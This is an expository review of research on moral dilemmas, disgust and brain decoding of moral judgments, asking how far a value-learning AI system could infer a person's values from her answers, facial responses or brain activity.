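People who donate a kidney to a stranger make a serious personal sacrifice to help them. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* cites studies in which such donors had larger right amygdalae than other people and were better at recognising fearful expressions. Psychopathy, by contrast, is associated with smaller amygdalae, poorer recognition of fear and more sacrificial answers to dilemmas. If a value learner treated a weak emotional response to harm as evidence of impartial concern, it would probably underestimate the concern of people like these donors.

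Conway, Greene and colleagues replied in 2018 that they had always called an answer "utilitarian" because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motive. They also reported that philosophers who identify as utilitarians are especially likely to accept the sacrifices. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but a value learner needs to know the motive. If it inferred from Lena's answer that she cares equally about everyone, it might give her money to distant strangers when she meant only that five deaths are worse than one.

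### Separating concern for outcomes from aversion to harm

Someone might accept smothering a baby to save a group of people because they badly want to save the group, or because the smothering does not trouble them much. Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to distinguish these possibilities using process dissociation, which pairs dilemmas in which harm brings about the better outcome with similar ones in which it does not. For example, smothering the baby might save the group from death in one version but only spare them forced labour in the other. Caring about outcomes gives people a reason to refuse only in the second version, while objecting to the harm itself gives them a reason to refuse in both.

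The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm leads the person to refuse with probability D. This gives two rates of refusal:

R(harm does not pay) = U + (1 − U)·D

R(harm pays) = (1 − U)·D

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose Lena refuses 90% of the harms that don't improve the overall outcome and 60% of those that do. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A colleague who refuses 60% of both kinds has a U of 0 and a D of 0.6. Both accept the harm in 40% of the standard dilemmas, where it improves the overall outcome, but outcomes make no difference to the colleague's answers.

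According to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Conway and Gawronski found that memorising a string of digits lowered U. That supports dual-process theory, though Rehren found no significant effect after pooling the experiments that used this method. Process dissociation has been more useful in the dispute with Kahane. When Conway, Greene and colleagues analysed dilemma answers in the usual way, they reproduced many of his team's results. When they separated U from D, they found that antisocial traits were associated with lower D but not higher U. People with these traits therefore seem to accept more sacrifices because they object less to harm, while other people accept sacrifices partly out of concern for the victims they could save.

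A decoder trained on raw answers would not distinguish between these people. Process dissociation can't easily supply better labels, because U and D describe a person's pattern of answers over many cases, so engineers could not assign either value to the brain activity recorded during a particular dilemma.

### The CNI model

Process dissociation cannot distinguish a strong aversion to harm from a general preference for inaction, because in the usual dilemmas accepting the harm means acting and refusing it means doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which adds cases in which a moral norm requires action. The model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

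The model works through these in order. Consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the person stays inactive with probability I. With invented values of C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6, a person would act at these rates:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 | 0.14 |
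| A norm requires acting | 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.79 | 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49 |

The 0.35 is the chance that consequences do not determine the answer but the norm does (0.7 × 0.5). The 0.14 is the chance that neither determines it and the person acts anyway (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). A standard dilemma, in the top left cell, would show only that this person acts 44% of the time, and many combinations of C, N and I could produce that figure.

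*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* used the model and found that people who thought about their reasons before deciding gave norms more weight, so deliberation does not always favour the greater good. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people who had to say what they would do had a stronger preference for inaction and were less sensitive to norms than people who judged whether the act was acceptable. A decoder trained on answers to "Would you push him?" would therefore learn to predict something somewhat different from one trained on answers to "Is it acceptable to push him?"

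Critics doubt that people consider consequences, norms and inaction in a fixed order, and the order assumed affects the results. In the invented example, people act 35 percentage points more often when a norm requires it than when a norm forbids it, but the model gives an N of 0.5 because it counts only the occasions that consequences have not already decided. *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* favours the CAN algorithm, which calculates similar quantities directly from each person's answers without assuming an order. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin object that participants may disagree with the researchers about which norm applies or which outcome is better, a problem that a new formula can't fix. Someone who thinks that a rescue plan will fail may refuse it out of concern for consequences, but her refusal would lower her C in the model.

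The original set of 24 dilemmas was also small for measuring individuals. Researchers later expanded it to 48 for that purpose, according to *To kill or not to kill*.

### Real shocks and imagined ones

All these methods analyse what people say about imaginary cases. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) compared such answers with choices that seemed to have real victims. They gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to reduce or prevent an electric shock to another person. Any money left at the end could grow as much as tenfold. The participants had met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and had felt a mild shock themselves. They watched a recording of the shocks that they believed was live. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

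On average, the readers said they would keep £1.53, while the people with real money kept £12.52. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted the opposite, that people would do less harm when the shocks were real.

A follow-up experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues suggests that much of the original gap came from the sparse description of the imaginary version, rather than from people misreporting their values. As the imaginary version became more detailed, people said they would keep more money. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 trials with imaginary money. They kept about as much as the people with real money. Participants in these experiments weighed another person's pain against their own profit, so their choices show little about sacrificing one person to save several. People who keep the money may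 also still think that they should have spent it.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) came closer to the switch case. In a laboratory, students faced two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from the five to the one. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the 83 who only read about them said they would.

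However, people are not always more willing to make the sacrifice in real choices than in hypothetical ones. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) cite their earlier experiment, in which participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. Fewer people did this than said they would.

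| | Imagined choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept from £20 while another person received shocks (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Redirected the shock to one mouse (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% |
| Redirected the loss of a meal, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% |
| Redirected the loss of a meal, Chinese participants (Colman and colleagues) | 73% | 49% |

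A value learner could not correct for the gap between stated and actual willingness to sacrifice by adding a fixed amount to everyone's answers, because the answers overstate willingness in some cases and understate it in others. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) suggests some reasons for the difference. The orphanage participants were taking away part of a gift that the experiment had provided, and the children were on another continent and would feel the effect weeks later.

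### Whether the answers predict what a person does

The mouse study became controversial for another result, which was that students' answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button. The students had rated ten of these dilemmas one or two weeks before they saw the cages. The ratings did predict what the other group said about the imaginary mice. Empathy and psychopathic traits did not predict the real choice either. But students who had favoured sacrifices in the dilemmas pressed the button faster, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it. This is awkward for a value learner, because the dilemma answers predicted how students felt about the choice better than they predicted the choice itself.

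Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, objected that finding a significant result in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Each extra point on the five-point rating scale multiplied the odds of choosing the sacrifice by 2.14 for imaginary mice and by 1.35 for real ones. Evans and Brandt tested the difference between these figures directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point but replied that the study had too few participants for that test. The dilemmas may therefore have predicted real choices weakly, or not at all.

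Plunkett and Greene (2019) found a marginally significant link after combining the students' ratings of the two options in each dilemma into one score. They also argued that trolley cases are most useful for comparing responses to different cases, such as the switch and the footbridge, and less useful for comparing individuals. This argument defends much of the earlier research, but it is also a reason for engineers to be cautious about inferring one user's values from her dilemma answers.

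Colman and colleagues doubted that students familiar with famous fake-shock experiments would believe the shocks were real. On average, participants were 55% sure that the mice would not be shocked, though only 12 were completely certain. Removing the sceptics did not change the results.

Bostyn's group later replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants chose whether to let two volunteers receive a painful shock or direct it to a third. The paper reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices. In an article for a general audience, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". The study's evidence for a link is stronger than the mouse study's evidence against one, because the newer study was much larger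 and the victims were human. Physical closeness to the volunteers had no significant effect on the choice.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Others explained that the two volunteers at least had each other, or that they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A decoder that sorted every answer into "utilitarian" or "duty" would misdescribe these people. It might even classify a switch as a change in values, when those who switched had been trying to be fair all along.

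Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested prediction over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier and gave them versions in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People whose earlier answers had always minimised the damage were 13 percentage points more likely than others to do the same with real bonuses. In scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant by the usual two-sided test. More than 80% of participants minimised the losses in all of these scenarios, so there was little variation to predict. People may also find it much easier to sacrifice a stranger's dollar than to hurt someone.

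Even if people's answers to imaginary trolley cases predicted their real trolley choices, they might not predict other moral choices. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel had people play six games that set good ends against questionable means. Between 20% and 44% of choices did not favour the better outcome, but individuals did not make such choices consistently from game to game. A person's choice in the trolley game predicted none of their other choices between ends and means. People were much more consistent when they weighed their own interests against other people's, but their generosity was unrelated to how they chose between ends and means. If these results hold more widely, a decoder that perfectly predicted Lena's answer to the footbridge case would be little help in predicting whether she would lie to prevent harm or how much she would give to a stranger.

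## Disgust and approval measured in the face, the body and the brain

Answers to trolley cases would make poor labels for a decoder, so engineers might train one on feelings instead. Disgust looks promising because people often call cheats and bullies disgusting, and because researchers can easily provoke it with a bitter drink or a photograph of rotten food. Psychologists use "distaste" for the response to a bad taste and "core disgust" for revulsion at things like rotten food, vomit and faeces. "Moral disgust" is the disgust people report at wrongdoing.

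Core and moral disgust may not be the same state. *Rotten to the core* summarises an evolutionary account in which core disgust developed from distaste and later spread to social and moral offences. If that account is right, engineers could use a decoder trained with pictures of mould to detect Lena's contempt for her colleague. Sceptics think that people who call a cheat disgusting mostly mean that they are angry with him. If the sceptics are right, the decoder would detect Lena's reaction to the mould in her kitchen but miss her contempt.

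### Bad tastes and bad offers

Self-reports can't settle this dispute, because English speakers also use "disgusting" for things that merely annoy them. In 2009, psychologists in Toronto looked for disgust in the face by placing electrodes over the levator labii, a muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose. The muscle was more active when 27 people drank bitter, salty and sour liquids than when they drank water or something sweet. In another experiment, it responded to pictures of faeces, injuries and insects, but not to sad pictures that were just as unpleasant.

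The psychologists then had 16 people respond to proposed splits of $10 in the ultimatum game. Players showed more muscle activity when someone proposed to keep $9 than when the offer was fairer. To avoid the word "disgust", they asked players how well photographs of seven facial expressions matched their feelings. Players rated the disgusted face as a better match for their response to unfair offers than the angry face. Muscle activity also rose with the disgust ratings (correlation of 0.61) but barely with the anger ratings (0.14).

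This is good evidence that an unfair offer can provoke the same facial movement as a bad taste, but weaker evidence about morality. Players reacted in almost the same way when they thought a computer had made the offer, and few people would say a computer had wronged them. They were also losing money, so they may just have been reacting to a bad deal. The correlations used responses averaged across players, so they don't show how much anyone could learn from one person's upper-lip movements.

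A 2016 imaging experiment tested whether unfairness resembles disgust in particular or unpleasant experiences in general. Nineteen women played the ultimatum game and also received painful electric shocks and nasty tastes, which the researchers had adjusted to be equally unpleasant. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish one kind of unpleasant event from neutral events, then tested them on another kind.

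In the left anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, a classifier trained on disgusting tastes could detect unfair offers, but so could one trained on pain. The shared pattern therefore seems to reflect unpleasantness, not disgust. It was also faint, with the weakest of these results corresponding to about 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the right anterior insula, classifiers could detect pain, disgust and unfairness separately, but those trained on pain or disgust could not detect unfairness.

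Pooled data also suggest a mixture of emotions. *Does unfairness evoke anger or disgust?* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined imaging studies with 3,266 participants. Unfairness activated a part of the anterior insula that anger also activates, as well as a part of the middle insula and some frontal regions that disgust also activates. A system could not tell from an insula response to an unfair offer whether the person was angry, disgusted or both.

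### A brain signature for disgust

Since no single region identifies disgust, researchers have tried using the whole brain. A brain signature is a fixed pattern of weights that turns a brain image into one score:

S = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the activity in the first small cube of brain, w₁ is that cube's weight, and b is a constant. Weights tend to be positive for cubes whose activity rises with disgust and negative for those whose activity falls. The formula gives a disgust score to any brain image, including one from someone doing arithmetic, so researchers have to check what else raises the score.

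Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A neurofunctional signature of subjective disgust generalizes to oral distaste*, built a signature of disgust from brain scans of 78 people. The participants rated their disgust at pictures from 1 (none or very little) to 5 (very strong). A learning algorithm chose the weights that best predicted the ratings. The researchers then applied these fixed weights to people whose data they had not used to build the signature.

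| Test | People |
|---|---|
| Disgusting pictures, planned validation | 30 |
| Core disgust, two further samples | 34 and 26 |
| Unpleasant tastes | 30 |
| Unfair offers | 43 |

Gan and colleagues reported that the signature predicted disgust accurately in the validation group and generalised to all the other tests. Hopp, Youk and colleagues later analysed the validation data in *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations of moral wrongness*. They found a correlation between scores and disgust ratings of 0.62 across the whole group and an average of 0.89 within individuals.

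Researchers who run this kind of test first combine a person's responses to all the pictures she gave the same rating. Each person then contributes at most five points, and much of the noise from individual pictures averages out. The figure of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that the signature could accurately read a single reaction, such as Lena's response to one sentence in a chat, because there would be no other responses to average with it.

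*Rotten to the core* adds that no single region or network predicted disgust as well as the whole brain. This is a problem for wearable devices, which can't record the whole brain. The disgust signature also overlapped with existing signatures for fear and general negative feeling, although each was best at predicting the feeling it was built for.

Only the test with unfair offers concerns morality. Participants received 20 proposals for splitting 100 yuan, ranging from an even split to one that gave them 2.50, which the researchers sorted into five levels of unfairness. Before seeing each proposal, participants said how much they expected to get, so the lowest offers were probably disappointing as well as unfair. As in the Toronto experiment, the participants were the victims, and their own money was at stake. Lena had nothing to lose when her colleague reported their friend, and the colleague's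 offence, if he committed one, was disloyalty. Success with unfair offers does not show that the signature would detect moral disapproval of that kind.

### The disgust signature and moral wrongs

Hopp and colleagues tested the disgust signature on a much wider range of offences. Their 151 participants, at two American universities and the University of Amsterdam, read short written descriptions of acts that included cruelty, cheating, disloyalty and degrading behaviour, and rated how wrong each act was from 1 to 4. The researchers compared the disgust signature with an older signature for negative feelings about pictures and with their own signature for moral wrongness. The table gives the correlation between each signature's scores and the participants' ratings.

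| What people rated | Disgust signature | Negative-feeling signature | Wrongness signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust at pictures | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Negative feeling about pictures | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Moral wrongness, four samples | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.16 to 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.78 |

The disgust signature accounted for about 38% of the variation in disgust ratings but no more than about 2% of the variation in wrongness ratings. Hopp and colleagues compared each person's responses to acts that person had rated 4 and 3 for wrongness. The signature gave the acts rated 4 a higher score in 73% to 87% of people, depending on the sample. It could not reliably distinguish a 3 from a 2 or a 2 from a 1 in any sample. It may have separated out the worst acts simply because they involved more physically disgusting details. Either way, a system that relied on the signature would probably overlook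 less serious wrongs, such as padding expenses.

The disgust and negative-feeling signatures were both built with pictures, while the moral cases were written descriptions. Yet the negative-feeling signature's scores followed wrongness more closely in all four samples, so the change from pictures to text can't fully explain the disgust signature's weaker results. It seems more likely that reading about wrongdoing makes people feel bad in a way that is mostly not disgust.

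A high score may also reflect a person's temperament more than her values. *Disgust propensity, not disgust sensitivity, shapes the reactivity of a subjective disgust circuit*, a 2025 study of 142 people, links how readily people feel disgust, but not how much the feeling bothers them, to the strength of the brain's response to disgusting pictures. A system that compared raw scores between users could mistake a squeamish person for one with strict principles.

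### Disgusting details in moral stories

Earlier imaging studies seemed to show that moral and core disgust activate the same brain regions. In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) suspected that the stories used in those studies caused the overlap. In one study, men read about incest and about killing a sister's child, both of which bring bodily details to mind. Such stories would activate regions involved in core disgust even if the wrongdoing itself did not disgust anyone.

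To separate the two, Oaten and colleagues wrote pairs of stories with the same revolting content. In one story a man lets his dog foul a children's sandpit, and in its partner someone only notices the mess. They added stories that were more disgusting but involved no wrongdoing, such as an attack of diarrhoea, and stories about wrongdoing that weren't revolting, such as stealing from a church collection box. Twenty students rated all the stories on scales from 1 to 7.

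| Stories | Disgust | Anger | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing with revolting content | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| The same content without wrongdoing | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| More revolting content without wrongdoing | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wrongdoing without revolting content | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Adding wrongdoing to the same content raised the disgust ratings by 1.5 points and the anger ratings by 2.2. People also rated theft, rudeness and queue-jumping about as disgusting as a cockroach on a plate and the other scenes in the second row. Either wrongdoing can disgust people without physically disgusting content, or the students were using "disgusted" to mean "angry". The ratings alone fit both explanations, which is a problem for using them as decoder labels.

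The researchers then scanned 22 other people as they read the stories. All three sets with revolting content produced similar activity when compared with neutral stories. The more revolting stories without wrongdoing activated the insula and visual areas more than the milder ones did. When the researchers subtracted the activity for the matched scenes from the activity for wrongdoing with the same content, little remained, none of it in the insula. One remaining cluster was in the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. The anger stories had produced their most extensive activity in that same gyrus. Oaten and colleagues concluded that the overlap between moral and core disgust came from the revolting content, and that wrongdoing added something closer to anger.

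Their first conclusion is persuasive as a criticism of the earlier studies, which had no matched stories, but less secure as a claim that moral disgust does not exist. With 22 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Each participant also read each story about three times, and disgust fades with repetition. The link to anger is a reverse inference from activity in a region that is active in many tasks involving language. Because the statistical threshold was lenient, some of the small remaining clusters could be false positives.

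*Common and distinct neurofunctional representations of core and social disgust*, a meta-analysis by Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), found that core and "social" disgust both activate the anterior insula. Social disgust here means the brain's processing of disgust as a social signal, such as another person's disgusted face, rather than disgust at wrongdoing, so the finding does not settle whether moral disgust activates the same region. The overlap still matters for implicit feedback, because a video of someone gagging could produce part of the response that a decoder has learned to associate with the viewer's own revulsion.

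Brain injury can alter some forms of disgust without altering core or moral disgust. Ten patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than other people to do things like wear a busker's scarf, but they avoided physically and morally disgusting things at normal rates. Their normal avoidance of morally disgusting things fits the earlier finding that such patients still condemn plain wrongs. The results leave open whether core and moral disgust share a mechanism elsewhere in the brain.

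### Whether added disgust changes a verdict

Disgust could still influence moral verdicts even if wrongdoing rarely causes it. Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment suggested that it does, and Schnall, Haidt and colleagues used simpler methods in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008). They exposed people to a bad smell, a filthy room, an unpleasant memory or a revolting film clip. The participants' moral judgments became harsher, although in three of the four experiments this happened mainly in people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

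Later evidence has been much less favourable. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 studies in which the source of the disgust was unrelated to the act people were judging. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect that disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells. In one well-known experiment with 57 participants, a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) ran a direct replication with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found no reliable effect.

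Lim, Kurnianingsih and colleagues (2017), in *Moral judgment modulation by disgust priming via altered fronto-temporal functional connectivity*, looked for the effect in the brain. Before each sacrificial dilemma, they showed 19 people a disgusted or neutral face for about 17 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that they wouldn't consciously notice it. On average, participants found the sacrifice less acceptable after the disgusted faces, but their average brain activity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of face.

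The same team had previously found that disgusted faces made people with high disgust sensitivity more accepting of sacrifices and people with low sensitivity less accepting. In the scanner experiment, this relationship was almost absent (a correlation of 0.02). Lim and colleagues suggest that careless answers to the sensitivity questionnaire may partly explain this. They also linked changes in people's judgments to changes in how closely activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed activity in the right TPJ. They report a correlation of −0.31 with a p-value of 0.01, but in a sample of 19 that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.2, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The experiment adds little support to the contested claim that irrelevant disgust changes moral judgment. Even if the effect on verdicts is real, disgusted faces might cause it by signalling someone else's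 disapproval rather than by disgusting the viewer.

Disgust may matter more when its source is the person being judged. In one set of experiments, people considered adults with disgusting habits more immoral when they did something wrong and less praiseworthy when they did something kind. If Lena reads a story next to an overflowing bin, her disgust could rise while her verdict stays the same, and a value-learning system would mistake her disgust for disapproval. If the story is about a man who picks his nose, her disgust might affect her verdict too. Her disgust and her verdict would then agree, but she would probably not want the system to learn that people who pick their noses deserve less credit for kindness.

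### Responses to good acts

A value learner also has to recognise approval, which is more than the absence of disgust. Lena feels neither disgust nor admiration when someone ties his shoes. Researchers know much less about how the brain responds to good acts than to bad ones.

Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026), in *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, scanned the brains of 96 people while they watched a 70-minute film set in the Finnish Civil War. The viewers did not have to judge anything. A separate group of 43 people rated short clips for 20 qualities, such as care, cheating and loyalty. These qualities fell into four groups, which the researchers called virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. The researchers compared the ratings with the viewers' brain activity.

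Vice was associated with activity in a large network that included the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate. Virtue was associated with activity in a smaller area, although this included parts of the temporal lobe that did not respond to vice. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may need less mental and emotional effort to recognise good behaviour. However, the vice group also included arousal and displeasure, while the virtue group included pleasure and calmness, so some of the difference may be between tense scenes and quiet ones. The results also do not show what any viewer approved of, because the ratings came from other people. A viewer who sided with the rebels might have approved of a scene that the raters thought cruel.

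Asking people in the scanner for their own judgments avoids this last problem. For *Neural underpinnings of morality judgment and moral aesthetic judgment* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2021), 22 women looked at drawings of men, for example helping an old man across the road or beating him. They rated how good or bad some of the acts were, and how morally beautiful or ugly others were. Judgments of beauty and ugliness involved regions linked to understanding intentions and emotions. Judgments of goodness and badness involved a different set of frontal, parietal and visual areas, where goodness and badness produced similar patterns. Activity in those areas might therefore show that a person is making a moral evaluation without showing whether it is favourable.

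Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Tsukiura and Cabeza in which better acts produced more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, and less in the insula. Worse acts had the reverse effect. A signal like this would be much more useful for detecting approval, but both regions responded in the same way to more attractive faces. If Lena watched a handsome man return a lost wallet, a system that recorded these regions could not separate her response to his honesty from her response to his looks.

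Insula activity is also an unreliable sign of disapproval, because admirable acts can trigger it too. Haidt and Keltner use the term moral elevation for the feeling of being moved by someone's goodness and wanting to do good oneself. In the studies that Cheng and colleagues review, elevation activated the anterior insula, along with the TPJ and other regions involved in understanding people. A system that treated insula activity as moral disgust could therefore record a user's admiration as disapproval.

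Yu, Koban and colleagues (2020) also built a brain signature for guilt, which is closer to a moral evaluation than disgust is. They derived it from experiments in which participants' mistakes caused another person pain. But guilt concerns one's own conduct, so a guilt signature might help a system learn what Lena regrets doing to her friends, but not what she thinks of her colleague.

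## Decoding moral judgments from patterns of brain activity

Disgust and guilt are at best partial clues to a moral verdict, so some researchers train decoders on moral judgments themselves. If such a decoder responds when Lena reads that her colleague reported their friend, it may have detected that the sentence concerns right and wrong, that the offence is disloyalty rather than cruelty, or that Lena disapproves. A chatbot could work out the first two from the text alone, so a value learner needs the decoder mainly to detect her disapproval, the task at which decoders have so far had the least success.

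### From a recording to a prediction

A decoder's input is a list of numbers, called features, that describe a stretch of brain activity. In an EEG experiment with 64 electrodes, a researcher might average the voltage at each electrode in each of 12 successive 50-millisecond windows after a word appears, which gives 768 features per word. In fMRI, the features are usually activity levels in small cubes of brain. The decoder has to predict each example's label, such as "agrees" or "disagrees", from its features.

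Most researchers use a linear classifier, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain. It computes the same kind of weighted sum as a brain signature:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A classifier also has a cut-off, so it might predict "disagrees" when s is above zero and "agrees" when s is below zero. With two features, weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and b = −0.4, a recording of (3, −1) gives s = 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the prediction is "disagrees". A recording of (1, −1) gives s = −0.7, so the prediction is "agrees".

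Linear discriminant analysis, a common way to train a decoder, sets the weights to w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average patterns for the two labels and Σ describes how the features vary around those averages. Roughly, a feature gets a large weight if its average differs between the labels and it varies little within each label.

With 768 weights and only 144 training examples, a classifier can almost always sort those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test it on examples it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

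Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50% accuracy on average, but a lucky guesser can do much better on a short test. On 29 examples, a guesser gets at least 19 right, or 66%, about 7% of the time. To measure what accuracy luck alone can produce, researchers shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and record its accuracy, many times over. Guessing can also be more accurate when one label is more common. If Lena agrees with 80% of what a chatbot writes, a decoder that always predicts agreement will be right 80% of the time without using her brain activity.

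### New examples and new people

Researchers often train and test a decoder on different examples from the same person. This helps because brains vary a good deal from person to person, but each new user has to supply labelled examples first. Lena would have to give a chatbot a hundred or more explicit verdicts before it could start to use her implicit ones.

The alternative is to train a decoder on one group of people and apply it to others. The table shows how accuracy changed when this was done with the signature of moral wrongness that Hopp and colleagues built. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the signature's predictions and people's ratings, which ran from 1 to 4.

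| Tested on | Correlation across the group | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 people in the training group, by cross-validation | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 30 other people at the same university | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 27 people at Duke University | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| 30 people at the University of Amsterdam | 0.42 | 1.03 |

The average within-person correlation stayed at 0.8 or higher in every group. The signature could therefore put one person's brain images in roughly the right order, once the researchers had averaged the images for each rating, but the overall level of the scores varied from person to person. For new people, its predictions were only slightly better than guessing 2.5 every time, which gives an error of 1.12 if all four ratings are equally common. Engineers could not choose one score that means "wrong" for every user. They would have to calibrate the signature on each person's own verdicts,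 so they would still need explicit answers.

### Deliberate and accidental harm

The best-known decoding result concerns the agent's intention. Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013) studied the right TPJ in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*. Hopp and colleagues later reanalysed a set of scans from this research, in which people read stories about their own imagined conduct, such as making a salad for their grandmother. Each story gave the background, the act and the outcome. Participants then had four seconds to read whether the harm was intentional, before rating how wrong the behaviour was.

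Koster-Hale and colleagues found that patterns of activity in the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) differed between deliberate and accidental harm, and that individual differences in these patterns predicted how people's moral judgments varied. They found neither effect in the other regions they examined. In autistic adults, the patterns did not distinguish the two kinds of harm.

Stories about accidents and stories about deliberate harm must use different words to reveal the intention, so a decoder might be detecting the wording rather than the intention. But wording should also affect language regions, and the effect was specific to the right TPJ, which counts against this explanation. The stimulation experiments provide independent evidence that this region contributes to the judgment, since pulses to it changed how people judged failed attempts to harm. Few other decoding results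 about morality have such evidence.

Intention is still only an input to the verdict, even though people with different patterns of brain activity tend to judge differently. That link comes from comparing people with one another, and it is far from enough to predict what one person will say about a particular story.

The signal may also be missing for some users and some kinds of offence. A system that relied on it would learn little about an autistic user's moral judgments, and would be wrong to conclude that the user doesn't care whether harm was deliberate. Using some of the same scans, Chakroff and colleagues reported in 2016 that the brain encodes intent for harmful acts but not for impure ones, which fits the earlier finding that innocent intentions excuse accidental incest less than accidental injury.

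### Which kind of wrong

Moral foundations theory holds that people judge conduct by several separate concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. If the brain handles these concerns differently, a decoder should be able to identify which one a person is considering. Hopp, Amir and colleagues tested this in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023) by scanning 64 people while they rated short descriptions of wrongdoing and, for comparison, breaches of mere convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

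Every kind of moral offence produced more activity than breaches of convention in a shared set of regions, including the TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex, but the finer patterns differed between moral concerns. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* reports that a decoder could reliably use these patterns to identify which concern a person was judging.

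The later work on moral wrongness gives some idea which concerns are easiest to separate. Hopp and colleagues trained a separate wrongness model for each kind of offence, splitting care into physical and emotional harm, and applied every model to every kind. The matching model always had the highest average score. The margin was clear for sanctity, where the matching model scored 0.84 and the physical-harm model 0.57. The difference was not significant for authority, where the matching model scored 0.14 and the loyalty model 0.09. Liberty and fairness were also hard to tell apart. These are averages, so the success rate for a single story could be much lower.

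Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, got a more mixed result from 27 people. They looked for independent patterns linking brain activity to the task, and would have taken one pattern per moral concern as strong support for the theory. They found two, which distinguished moral offences from breaches of convention and set purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness apart from the rest. Contrary to the theory, authority did not group with loyalty and purity.

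Differences between the stories may explain much of this. A story about cheating in an exam and a story about a degrading sexual act differ in their settings, the images they call up and how upsetting they are. A decoder could separate them on any of these grounds without detecting a moral evaluation. Breaches of convention are a good control for the difference between moral and merely odd behaviour, but not for the differences between one moral offence and another. Controlling for those would take matched stories with the same content and no wrongdoing, like the ones Oaten and colleagues wrote for disgust.

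Films make the problem harder, because a decoder trained on them might detect social interaction instead of moral content. Chen and colleagues compared their map of responses to moral content in a film with an earlier map of responses to social content in general, though they did not train a decoder. Regions that responded to more social features also responded to more moral qualities. The overlap was weaker deep in the brain, where regions linked to emotion responded more widely to moral content.

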